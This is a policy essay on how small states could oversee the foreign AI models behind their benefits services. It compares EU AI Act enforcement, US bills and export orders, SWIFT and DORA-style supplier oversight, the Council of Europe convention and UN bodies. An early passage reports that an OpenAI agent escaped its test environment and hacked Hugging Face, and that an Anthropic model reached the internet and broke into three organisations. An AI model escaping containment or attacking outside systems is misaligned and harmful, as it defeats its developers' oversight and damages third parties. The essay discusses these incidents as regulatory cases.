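The AI Office prefers to begin with talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls "a first tool of choice". But it moved to formal requests fairly quickly. By 26 August it had sent them to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, asking about their safety and security measures and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

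The first serious test of these powers involves OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during tests and broke into three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews).

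On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a good defence. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. But the risk has to arise at EU level, which may be why the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

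The exemption matters less for public services. The update that made the three benefits assistants worse was a released version, so the provider would have to document it regardless of how the argument about testing is resolved.

An agency is more likely to be disappointed by the Commission's speed and staffing. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023, and fined X €120 million two years later. A provider may replace a model in less time than that. Before the new powers began, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. The Commission plans a separate EU centre for evaluating models, which it expects to be operating in 2027 (European Commission, 2026).

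### What this protects outside the EU

A Ukrainian or Albanian ministry benefits from EU enforcement only if the provider changes the model for everyone. The provider is likely to do so if the Commission requires a change in training, because maintaining two versions of a model is expensive. The ministry is unlikely to benefit if the Commission only restricts the model in the EU or demands documents, which the AI Office keeps confidential.

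Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. Ukraine could ask for such an agreement. Its regulators could then see some of what the AI Office sees, but they still couldn't question the provider or start a case.

A host state can also act alone by blocking a product. Indonesia and Malaysia banned xAI's chatbot Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of women and children. Both lifted their bans within weeks, after X, the social network that carries Grok, promised changes. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) casts doubt on whether such broad bans meet the human rights tests of necessity and proportionality. A ban would also cut off a benefits agency's assistant if it relied on the blocked product.

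### American law, federal and state

The United States, as the home state of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has the most direct power over them, but Congress has not yet given any regulator general power over their models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals that were before Congress in December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

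- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

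That liability rule might help people abroad if the final text let them use it. The rule is better suited to an agent that breaks into a company's computers than to an assistant that misstates an income limit. The approval scheme would not help country B's benefits agency directly, since an American evaluator looking for dangerous abilities has no reason to test a model on another country's benefit rules.

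States have moved faster, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California's law makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, so officials in other countries can read them too. But the law is concerned with catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The update in the three-country example, which adds 12,500 wrong answers a month, falls far below that threshold.

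### When the home state switches a model off

In a letter that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department forbade the company to give any foreign national access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

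The government had reason to worry because the models could reportedly find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had also reportedly raised the alarm. Anthropic replied that the bypass method was narrow and that other companies' models could find the same flaws without a bypass. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent, fair and clear statutory process.

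Foreign governments had no part in the decision. Britain asked the White House for an exception and learned that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU had to negotiate for access with Washington rather than with Anthropic. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later the department withdrew the order (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

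The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The June letter treated remote use of a model as an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the order's withdrawal probably left the court little to decide.

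The Next Web names government bodies and researchers that lost access, but no service for the public. Anthropic's other models kept running, so an assistant built on one of them would have kept working. That was as much luck as design, because if the order had covered an older model inside an entitlement system, claims would have stopped that evening, and the man appealing against his disability decision could no longer have had his file rerun. Contract terms on notice and access to old versions would not have helped, because a provider has to obey its own government first.

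A dispute over email had raised the same fear a year earlier. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss service.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both statements can be true, since one concerns the court's contract and the other the official's mailbox. They leave open who decided to disconnect him and whether Microsoft would have done so if the court had refused. The court later chose a German open-source office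 suite to replace Microsoft's.

Microsoft had meanwhile promised European governments that it would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and offered to write this into their contracts. An agency could ask an AI provider for the same commitment. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but obeyed it the same day, so such a clause would probably shorten an interruption rather than prevent one.

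### Joint oversight of SWIFT

Central banks faced a similar problem long before AI. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 financial institutions. A failure at SWIFT could stop payments in countries that have no authority over a Belgian company.

The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight of SWIFT, and the other central banks of the Group of Ten, a set of large industrial economies, take part under agreements with the Belgian bank. They check SWIFT against shared expectations on matters such as security, reliability and planning for new technology. Since 2012 a wider forum has included central banks from countries such as India, South Africa and Turkey. The arrangement gives the overseers no power to fine SWIFT or give it orders, so they rely on persuasion. Their persuasion carries weight because the same central banks often supervise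 the banks that own and use SWIFT.

This kind of oversight suits model providers because one authority does the detailed work, so the company doesn't face 30 separate inspections. Each country remains responsible for its own institutions, and the authorities pool what they learn, which the three benefits agencies could not do.

It also has a clear limit, because neither the home jurisdiction nor the most powerful state gave up its own power over SWIFT by joining the oversight group. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 because EU law required it to. In 2018 it suspended some of them again under threat of American sanctions, although the EU wanted trade with Iran to continue. A forum for AI providers would not have stopped the June order.

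### How the EU oversees technology suppliers to banks

The EU built a stronger version for finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force for banks and insurers since January 2025, lets three European financial authorities designate technology suppliers as critical. They consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how many important institutions rely on it, and how easily those institutions could replace it. These criteria resemble Schramm's tests for infrastructure, but a regulator applies them, using registers of contracts that every bank must keep. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

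One authority becomes the lead overseer for each supplier. It can demand documents, inspect premises and ask for reports on what the supplier has fixed. If the supplier refuses, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. A supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within a year of being designated, so that the overseer has somebody to deal with.

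The overseer can force a supplier to hand over information but not to change its behaviour. After an inspection it issues recommendations, and the supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not. If it refuses, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. The recommendations therefore have force because the supplier could lose customers. Courts in Europe influenced the Security Council in a similar way, by controlling whether banks froze anyone's money.

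A version for public services could start with a register of the agencies that use each model. If the benefits authorities of countries A, B and C recommended that the provider keep the old model version available, the company would have 60 days to reply, and the three assistants would give about 25,000 extra wrong answers in that time. The overseers would therefore also need urgent powers like the Commission's.

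### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Treaties can include states outside the EU. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation whose 46 members include Ukraine and Albania, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can also join, and the United States, under President Biden, signed on the first day.

The convention applies to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". An integrator that runs a benefits assistant for a ministry fits that phrase fairly well, but a provider that sells the same model to everyone may not. Each state must also address the risks from other private companies, but it can choose whether to do so by applying the convention's duties or by taking other measures.

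States that join must give people enough information to contest decisions that AI systems substantially inform, let them complain to an authority, and tell them when they are dealing with a machine. These duties fall on states, so the woman in country B could not use them against a provider. There is no special court, but governments report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that.

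The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it was not yet in force at the end of 2025. It could still help small states, because every party has an equal place in the conference. If the parties agreed there on what "acting on their behalf" means, each could write that interpretation into its national law, making it harder for a provider to play one small market off against another.

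### The UN panel and dialogue

Every state has a place in the UN's arrangements. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first meetings were set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual summary of the evidence. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. Shortly afterwards, Rondeaux (2026) stressed in *AI Has a New Global Referee* that governments were still at an early stage in the conversation about governing AI.

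Neither body can require a company to hand over documents. The panel could still help a host state by studying how much worse models perform in small languages. Providers rarely disclose this, and a ministry can't easily measure it for every model on sale.

### Hernández's global agency

José Ignacio Hernández, a professor of administrative law, wants something much stronger. He starts from a proposal by the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel for a neutral, non-profit international agency for AI, and argues in The Regulatory Review's *A Global Administrative Law for an Era of AI* that it would need global administrative law behind it. He sets out three steps:

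1. Scholars and officials compare national systems and draw out shared principles, such as transparency, reason-giving, due process and proportionality.
2. Governments and civil society cooperate through networks and non-binding instruments.
3. States create a global body with powers to make rules and decide cases.

The first step is well advanced, since Kingsbury and colleagues identified a common core of principles in 2005. The second is under way in the OECD and the UN. Hernández concedes that the third is the hardest. Global structures still rest on treaties, so they depend on how well each government can carry them out. He thinks this problem is worst in the Global South, where some administrations are weak. Non-binding recommendations have the same problem, because each country has to put them into practice through its own administrative law.

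He says less about consent. A regulator that could overrule OpenAI would need the agreement of the United States, which cut off its closest allies in June without consulting them. Even if it agreed, the states with the most agencies and companies would have the most influence over the rules, and the critics from developing countries who distrusted global administrative law in 2005 would have the same complaint.

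### Where a small host state would have a voice

| Arrangement | Can it compel a provider? | Place for a small state |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, including withdrawal of a model | A seat on the advisory AI Board for EU members; none for others |
| Oversight of SWIFT | No, it relies on persuasion | Only some central banks take part |
| EU oversight of suppliers to finance | It compels information; regulators can stop banks using the service | National regulators take part, EU members only |
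| Council of Europe convention | No, its duties bind states | An equal place in the conference, once the state has ratified |
| UN panel and dialogue | No | Open to every state |

The arrangements that any country can join have no power over providers, and only EU members can join the one with the most power. A small state in the EU is therefore in a much better position than one outside it. Estonia can raise a problem with the AI Office through its own regulator, while a non-EU country of the same size would have to hope that someone able to act had the same problem.

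Combining the two kinds of arrangement looks more realistic than creating a new global body. Host states could set up a forum like SWIFT's, where any government whose entitlement systems run on a provider's models could take one seat. Members would share test results and version dates and agree on recommendations. Authorities with legal power, especially the European Commission, could then use the forum's findings as evidence, and governments outside the EU could apply the recommendations through their own agencies.

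Country B would gain most from this, because it sends too few queries to pressure the provider on its own. Country C might reasonably object to risking its own service for B's sake, and giving each country one seat would not oblige it to do so. But the evidence would be the same whoever produced it, and C's users would also be getting the extra wrong answers.

Only the home state can protect foreign users from its own orders. The exemption of 26 June shows that Washington can spare particular users when it wants to, and other governments could ask it to exempt their benefits and health systems before it issues the next order. Until it promises to do so, they need a second model ready, preferably one whose provider answers to a different government or one they run on their own computers.
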